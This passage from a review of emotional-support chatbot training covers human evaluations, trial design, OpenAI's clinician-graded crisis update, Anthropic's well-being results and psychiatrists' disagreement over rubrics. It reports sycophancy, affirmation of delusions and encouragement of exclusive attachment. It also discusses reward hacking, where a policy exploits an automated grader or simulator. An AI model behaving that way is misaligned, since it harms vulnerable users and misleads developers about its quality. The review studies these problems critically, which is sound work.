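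The arena included both Qwen3 models before training but neither after it. Its results therefore support using EIBench to compare existing models, but provide no direct evidence that people prefer the trained policies. Adding the two policies on the same terms would have taken at most 900 more comparisons, about a fifth of those already collected.

The omission matters because a simulator can rank ordinary models well and still be a poor target for training. None of the commercial models had been trained to score well with Qwen3-Max. A policy trained that way may have learned to give replies that Qwen3-Max overrates, and a correlation based on other models wouldn't reveal this. The fall from first and second place to eighth and tenth with the other simulator suggests that this is a practical concern.

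### People who rate trained systems

People have rated several of the trained systems, usually in small studies:

| System | Raters | What they judged | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARTNER | Six graduate students in clinical psychology | Edited replies to other people's posts | Four other models, and rewrites by people with clinical training |
| SUPPORTER | Crowdworkers | Their own chats with the systems | A strategy-predicting model |
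| PPDPP | Three annotators | Replies from several systems | Other systems |
| ESCRAG-R1 | Annotators | 100 conversations | GPT-4o with look-ups |
| CARE | Fifteen annotators with psychology backgrounds | Competing replies | Two systems trained on simulated users |
| All-in-One and One-by-One | Three annotators | Conversations about 50 situations, with GPT-5 as the seeker | A single-strategy model |

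Except for SUPPORTER's crowdworkers, these raters judged conversations they had not taken part in. They could notice a clumsy or generic reply, but they had nothing at stake in the advice.

Some of the results are also less certain than they look. ESCRAG-R1 beat GPT-4o in 57 of its 100 conversations. If GPT-4o won the other 43, the margin of error would be about 10 wins either way, so the result is consistent with an even split. The evidence would be stronger if many of the 43 were ties.

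The choice of comparison system matters even more. To isolate the effect of a reward, people would have to compare a policy with the same model just before reinforcement learning. A comparison with GPT-4o or a competing system shows which one people prefer, but the difference could come from the starting model, the imitation data or the look-ups. In CARE, annotators preferred a policy trained on a judge's rubrics to two policies trained on simulated users. But all three may have been better than a model without reinforcement learning, or the two trained on simulated users may have been worse than it.

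The multi-strategy study shows that people and a simulated seeker can disagree about trained systems. Zhu, Dou and colleagues had GPT-5 discuss each of the 50 situations with three systems. Three annotators from the researchers' institution then ranked the conversations from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

| System | Identifying the problem | Comforting | Suggestions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single strategy | 2.18 | 2.24 | 2.40 | 2.34 |
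| All-in-One with reasoning and reinforcement learning | 1.90 | 1.84 | 1.62 | 1.66 |
| One-by-One with reasoning and reinforcement learning | 1.92 | 1.92 | 1.98 | 2.00 |

One-by-One did better with the simulated seeker, but the annotators preferred All-in-One, mostly for its suggestions. Both trained systems beat the single-strategy model, which couldn't combine strategies and also lacked written reasoning and reinforcement learning. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the reward caused the preference, and Zhu, Dou and colleagues acknowledge that reasoning and reinforcement learning partly influenced it.

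*Dialogue Systems for Emotional Support via Value Reinforcement* (2025) trained a supporter model on simulated conversations, rewarding it for reinforcing the seeker's positive values. The training used direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Expert therapists particularly praised how the model validated seekers' challenges and emphasized the positive side of their situations. This praise doesn't necessarily mean that the model endorsed what seekers did. The researchers note that they didn't follow anyone over time, so whether the support had a lasting effect is unknown.

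### People who need support themselves

None of the evaluations above tested whether distressed people fared better after talking to a trained policy than after talking to its untrained version. Two trials from 2025 come closer in some respects, because real users talked to a chatbot for weeks and researchers measured how they fared.

The Therabot trial gave a therapy chatbot to adults with symptoms of depression or anxiety, or at risk of an eating disorder, and compared them with people on a waiting list. These are the kind of people emotional support is meant to help, but the developers had trained Therabot to imitate therapeutic conversations written with expert input and hadn't used an empathy judge or an emotion score as the reward. The comparison also tests only whether having this chatbot is better than having none, so even a large benefit wouldn't show which part of its training helped.

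Kirk and colleagues (2025) ran a month-long trial in the UK in which they directly adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking. This comes closer to testing what a supportive style does to people, since everyone in the trial could talk to an AI and the researchers controlled its behaviour. But training with an emotion reward might change several things together, such as praise, agreement and the amount of advice, so its effects can't be inferred from the effects of adjusting one trait. The trial does show that researchers can randomly assign people to different versions of a chatbot and follow them for weeks.

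A trial of these rewards would need at least three groups of people. The first would talk to the starting model, and the second to that model after training on an emotion reward. The third would talk to a model trained with the same scenarios and algorithm, but with a reward for something unrelated to feelings, such as clarity. Without the third group, a difference between the first two might come from the additional conversation training rather than the emotion reward.

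The difference between two versions of one chatbot is likely to be smaller than the difference between a chatbot and a waiting list. A standard estimate for the number of people needed in each group is

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference in outcome divided by its standard deviation. The two constants correspond to a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose that distress on a 100-point scale has a standard deviation of 25 and the reward improves it by 5 points. Then d is 0.2, and the trial needs about 392 people per group, or nearly 1,200 in all, before allowing for dropouts. An improvement half that size would require four times as many.

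Researchers should measure participants' distress after the conversation and again some weeks later. Ratings of the chatbot wouldn't be enough, because people tend to give higher ratings to a chatbot that affirms them. In the case of the woman and her sister, researchers would also want to know whether the two had spoken since, and whether the chatbot had endorsed claims it couldn't check. Participants would need access to human help throughout, and researchers would need a plan for anyone whose condition got worse.

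Before anyone runs a trial, researchers could check the reward itself with a cheaper study. They would ask real people to report their mood after each reply, then have the training simulator score the same replies without seeing those reports. A correlation between the two would be some evidence that the simulator's score measures how recipients feel. The comparison would be especially useful for replies that disagree with the person, where a simulator that follows a script may be least accurate.

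*Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (2024) uses a reward linked to help-seekers' own reports of how they felt. A language model is given ten finished conversations, each with the help-seeker's ratings of their negative emotion before and after, on a scale from 1 to 5. It then predicts the final rating for a new conversation, and the reward is based on that prediction. But in the three sets of ratings shown in the prompt, negative emotion falls from 4 to 2, from 4 to 1 and from 5 to 3. If most of the examples show improvement like this, the model could learn to predict relief after almost any conversation.

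ESConv has the same gap. Researchers could already test a simulator's predictions against its conversations, because the seekers rated their own distress. However, Liu and colleagues discarded more than half of the conversations they collected, partly because they required distress to have fallen. The discarded conversations would be more useful for this test, because a reward also has to recognize when support has failed.

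## Clinicians as graders: OpenAI's training for crisis conversations

A person in crisis may want a reply that makes the crisis worse, so neither their approval nor their mood is a safe reward. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) describes an attempt to use clinicians' views of a good reply instead. The company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025, about five months after it withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o. The work covered psychosis and mania, self-harm and suicide, and emotional reliance on the chatbot. All the figures for the update come from OpenAI.

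### Defining and counting the problem

OpenAI lists five steps: define the possible harms, start measuring them, have outside experts review the definitions, change the model and the product, and measure again. Its detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, describe the features of sensitive conversations and what the model should and shouldn't do in them. The guide to emotional reliance, for example, has to distinguish healthy use from signs of an exclusive attachment that leads a person to neglect their relationships, well-being or obligations.

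OpenAI also revised its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. It now states more explicitly that models should respect users' real-world relationships and avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may relate to mental distress.

OpenAI estimates that in a given week 0.07% of users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% have conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) gives the second figure as 1.2 million people a week. With the same total number of users, the first figure would be about 560,000 people.

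Such rare events are hard to count. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which is 100 in a million. Suppose a detector catches 99 of those 100 and wrongly flags 1% of the other messages. It would then flag about 10,000 ordinary messages, and only about one in a hundred flags would be correct. If it wrongly flagged 2%, the number of flagged messages would nearly double even though users hadn't changed. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially for reasons like this. It therefore also tests models before release on conversations chosen to be difficult.

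### What clinicians did, and what OpenAI doesn't disclose

OpenAI has a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them helped with this work. They wrote ideal replies to prompts, analysed the model's replies, rated the safety of replies from different models, or advised on the general approach. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to compare the new model with earlier ones.

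In the larger tests, language models scored the replies on a measure called "not_unsafe", according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). A reply passes if it contains nothing that the relevant company policy disallows.

OpenAI writes only that "we post-train the model", without saying how. This could mean training the model to imitate the clinicians' ideal replies, using reinforcement learning with an automated grader that applies the guides, or using a reward model trained on the clinicians' ratings. The choice matters because a model can exploit an automated grader's mistakes, and a reward model would learn the clinicians' disagreements along with their judgement.

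OpenAI also doesn't disclose how much weight any such reward had relative to users' feedback, or whether the same graders worked on both the training and the tests. Clinicians graded the finished model, but it's unknown whether their grades, or a language model's version of them, ever served as a reward.

### The reported improvements

| Area | Fall in undesired replies in real use | Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | Automated test score, August and October versions of GPT-5 |
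|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 65% | 39% (677 replies) | 27% and 92% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 52% (630 replies) | 77% and 91% |
| Emotional reliance | About 80% | 42% (507 replies) | 50% and 97% |

These percentages have different baselines. Clinicians compared the October model with GPT-4o, while the automated tests compared it with the August version of GPT-5. For self-harm, training doesn't explain all of the improvement in real use, because OpenAI also introduced other safeguards alongside the new model, such as sending sensitive conversations to safer models.

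The score rose from 27% to 92% on a test that OpenAI built around cases where its existing models weren't yet giving ideal replies, so a low starting score was part of the design. If a model's failures vary from one attempt to the next, rerunning it on the cases it failed will raise its score even without further training. The clinicians' comparison is probably a better guide to the size of the change, though OpenAI gives only relative figures for it. A fall of 39% could take the share of undesired replies from 50% to about 31%, or from 10% to about 6%.

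OpenAI's two documents also describe what looks like the same result differently. In its post, the company says the October model was 92% compliant with desired behaviour in mental health conversations. In the OpenAI addendum, the corresponding score of 0.926 is the share of replies without disallowed content, which is a much lower standard. A curt refusal followed by a hotline number might meet it, but few clinicians would call that an ideal reply.

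A model's safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI assembled long conversations that were particularly likely to cause failures, and estimates that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in them. The chart published with this result covers users who ask for instructions for suicide or self-harm. Refusing these requests is a fairly clear task. It is harder to keep declining to confirm a delusion, or to notice over several weeks that someone has stopped seeing friends.

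OpenAI's sample replies show the behavior it wanted. In one example, a user writes that planes are targeting him, stealing his thoughts and inserting new ones. The model acknowledges that he is scared, then tells him that no aircraft or outside force can steal or insert thoughts. It offers exercises for calming down and suggests contacting a professional or someone he trusts. RLVER's emotion score doesn't distinguish between accepting a user's feelings and accepting his beliefs, as this reply does.

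Another user says they prefer talking to AI over real people. The model replies that it is there to add to the good things people provide, "not replace them", and asks what makes talking to it feel easier. The question could help the person think about their friendships, but it also keeps the conversation going, so a guide against exclusive attachment evidently doesn't require the model to end the chat.

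### Later updates and outside tests

With GPT-5.3 Instant in March 2026, OpenAI introduced tests in which simulated users behave adversarially and, as in RLVER, react to the model's replies. The published scores for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm range from 0.832 to 1.000. OpenAI says these tests have enabled further safety improvements, which makes them a less independent measure of the model's safety.

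In May 2026, OpenAI described "safety summaries", meant to help ChatGPT recognize risks that become clear only over time. In everyday chats, users had no meaningful preference between replies written with and without them. This suggests the feature did no obvious harm to ordinary conversations, but a reward based on those preferences would have given OpenAI no reason to add it.

Outside researchers have applied a more demanding standard. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) simulated 90 conversations between three chatbots (GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3) and users at various levels of suicide risk. Clinicians employed by Spring Health, a mental health company, rated each conversation on five aspects of safety. Of their ratings, 30.7% were "Best Practice" and 23.9% were "High Potential for Harm".

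An automated judge using the same rubric found that in half of the conversations the chatbot failed to confirm whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. This doesn't contradict OpenAI's scores, since the study combined results for chatbots from two companies and didn't compare GPT-5 before and after the October update. A chatbot can avoid everything a policy disallows and still never ask the person about suicide, so how safe it appears depends heavily on the standard used.

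### Anthropic's account

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an account of its work on user well-being in December 2025 that is a little more open about the reward. The company says it uses reinforcement learning and defines an appropriate reply with two kinds of data: feedback from people about how Claude should act, and material based on Anthropic's thinking about Claude's ideal character. In-house experts advise on sensitive conversations. Anthropic doesn't publish the weights either.

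Its results depend heavily on the type of test:

| Share of appropriate responses | Opus 4.1 (older) | Opus 4.5 | Sonnet 4.5 | Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single messages with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm | 97.2% | 98.6% | 98.7% | 99.3% |
| Longer simulated conversations about suicide or self-harm | 56% | 86% | 78% | Not reported |
| Taking over a real conversation about mental health struggles | 36% | 91% | 73% | Not reported |
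| Taking over a real conversation that may have been sycophantic | Not reported | 10% | 16.5% | 37% |

The older model looked nearly as good as its successors on single messages, and a clear gap appeared only in longer conversations. For the tests with real conversations, Anthropic used chats that users had shared through its feedback button and had the newer model continue from where an older Claude model had stopped. The newer model treats the earlier replies as its own, which makes it harder for it to change direction.

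Opus 4.5 recovered well in conversations about mental health struggles and poorly in those that tested for sycophancy. Anthropic hadn't filtered the second set for bad replies, so the two rates aren't directly comparable. Still, Anthropic attributes the poor recovery to a trade-off between warmth and sycophancy. It had trained Haiku 4.5 to push back more, found that this could feel excessive to users, and made Opus 4.5 push back less. In a separate automated audit, all three newer models scored 70 to 85% lower than Opus 4.1 on both sycophancy and encouragement of delusions.

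Common Sense Media (2026), a non-profit that reviews technology for families, tested Claude using accounts that represented 13- to 17-year-olds, although Anthropic requires users to be adults. When testers signalled a crisis, Claude provided crisis resources and held firm when they pushed back or changed the subject. Explicit crises seem to be the easier part of the problem, because Common Sense Media still recommends that teenagers not use Claude for emotional support, on the grounds that it can't reliably judge when to inform, when to listen and when to refer someone to other help.

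### Three psychiatrists and one rubric

Using clinicians as graders makes most sense if they broadly agree on what a good reply is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three psychiatrists rate 360 replies from four language models. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes reviewing the rubric together and practising. Each then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including empathy, correctness and the severity of potential harm.

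The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and values below 0.40 count as poor. Agreement on the eight factors ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The graders disagreed most about replies that risked reinforcing hallucinations or supporting suicidal thoughts, and least about replies on ADHD.

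The lowest value was for "boundaries", meaning how clearly the chatbot conveys its limitations. One psychiatrist, Expert C, gave 92% of the replies a 2 for this. Expert C wanted an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI, not a professional, and few replies included one. Expert A was satisfied if the reply didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. In 163 of the 170 cases where Expert A gave a 4, Expert C gave a 2.

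Interviews suggested that the psychiatrists understood the rubric but had different ideas of good care. Expert A looked first for anything that could hurt someone. Expert B worried that a safe but cold reply would make the person close the chat and not try again. Expert C thought a reply could suit one cultural community and be completely wrong for another.

The study had only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States, so it can't establish how common such differences are. Differences in strictness partly explain the low correlations, because the measure treats a consistently strict rater as disagreeing with a lenient one even if both rank the replies in the same order. A constant difference in strictness wouldn't affect which replies GRPO reinforces, as long as the same people graded the whole group, because GRPO subtracts the group average. The dispute over boundaries is more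 than a difference in strictness, because it concerns what the chatbot should write.

### Why an average doesn't settle it

The usual remedy for disagreement between graders is to average their scores. This works when each score is the right answer plus some random error. Suppose instead that Experts B and C grade two replies that differ only in whether they include the reminder that the user is talking to an AI. Expert C wants the reminder. Expert B finds it cold. With invented scores:

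| | Without the reminder | With the reminder |
|---|---|---|
| Expert B | 4 | 2 |
| Expert C | 2 | 5 |
| Average | 3 | 3.5 |
| Average if Expert C gives 3 instead of 5 | 3 | 2.5 |

Training makes the reminder more common in the first case and less common in the second, although neither psychiatrist has changed their mind about which reply is better. The only difference is that Expert C used a narrower range of scores in the second case. How often the model reminds people in crisis that it is an AI would therefore depend on how readily one expert gives a score of five.

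More graders would make the average more stable, but it would reflect the mix of clinical philosophies on the panel. A company that hired mostly people like Expert A would get a different chatbot from one that hired people like Expert C. Discussing each case until everyone agrees has a similar problem, because someone has to give up a defensible position.

Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start, and keeping the scores for each approach separate. They also suggest treating strong disagreement as a reason for human review or more cautious behaviour. This helps with evaluation, but a developer training a single model still has to decide what it should write when Experts B and C disagree. Calling that choice a company decision would at least be more honest than presenting it as a clinical fact.

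### Agreement on clearly bad replies

Clinicians may not need to agree on fine distinctions if the reward mainly has to catch plainly bad replies, which should be easier to agree on. *Training Therapeutic Judges and Multi-Agent Systems for Human-Aligned Mental Health Support* (Rahman, Badawi and colleagues, 2026) reports 96% reliability among three licensed clinicians rating 267 replies when the question was only whether a reply was adequate. Most of the replies were good, though, with an average score above 4 out of 5. If 95% of replies are adequate, two people labeling at random in that proportion would agree about 90% of the time.

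The same caution applies to OpenAI's clinicians, who agreed on whether a reply was desirable in 71 to 77% of cases. If half of the replies were desirable, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and the clinicians were roughly 40 to 55% of the way from there to perfect agreement. If 80% were desirable, chance would produce 68%, and they were only about 10 to 30% of the way. OpenAI calls the reliability "fair" and doesn't publish the share of replies judged desirable.

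Bentley and colleagues provide the best evidence that clinicians can grade these conversations consistently. Their clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, and an automated judge's agreement with the clinicians' consensus was 0.81. The clinicians scored specific items, such as whether the chatbot asked a clear, direct question about suicidal thoughts, instead of giving a general impression. They also worked for the same company, trained together and received feedback along the way, which probably increased their agreement.

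This rubric settles some disputes in advance. For example, it classes a failure to remind the user that the chatbot is an AI as "Suboptimal but Low Potential for Harm". Experts A and C could both apply that rule correctly and still disagree about whether the reminder matters. Belli and colleagues, who developed the rubric further, acknowledge that the field has no consensus on best practice and that their guidance may change dramatically.

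Even with specific items, the most common disagreement was between the two extremes, "Best Practice" and "High Potential for Harm". The scoring rule may partly explain this, because a single serious fault determines the rating. If one clinician accepts "Are you safe tonight?" as a direct question and another doesn't, the same conversation can move from the top category to the bottom. The automated judges also missed 15 to 23% of the clinicians' consensus ratings of "High Potential for Harm". A policy trained against such a judge could exploit those misses.

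### Penalizing replies that users like

Despite these weaknesses, a reward based on a clinical guide can penalize a reply for its content even if the user enjoyed it. Suppose a lonely user writes, "You understand me better than my friends do," and the chatbot answers, "I'll always be here, and I'd never let you down like they have." The user might feel better, click thumbs-up and come back the next day. RLVER's score, OpenAI's user feedback and Chai's retention measure could all count the reply as a success, but it would presumably fail under OpenAI's guide to emotional reliance.

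Users may resent the result. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, acknowledging "strong reactions" from users as OpenAI began to route emotional conversations away from the model they had chosen. Some of those users may have been right to object, because a clinical reward can also penalize a reply that the user liked and that was good for them, as Expert B worried.

OpenAI's three areas also leave out most of a supportive chatbot's conversations. The woman whose sister forgot her birthday isn't psychotic, suicidal or attached to the chatbot. Conversations about ordinary conflicts can still go wrong. The Decoder describes an example from an Anthropic study in which someone asks Claude whether their partner is being manipulative. If Claude confirms this without asking anything further, it could distort the person's view of the relationship.

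Anthropic has since created training data on relationship guidance for two 2026 models. It reports that one of them, Opus 4.7, was sycophantic half as often as its predecessor in that area, with improvements in other areas too. But clinical expertise is less decisive in a family quarrel than in a crisis, because a psychiatrist can recognize a likely delusion in a transcript but can't tell from one sister's messages which sister is right.
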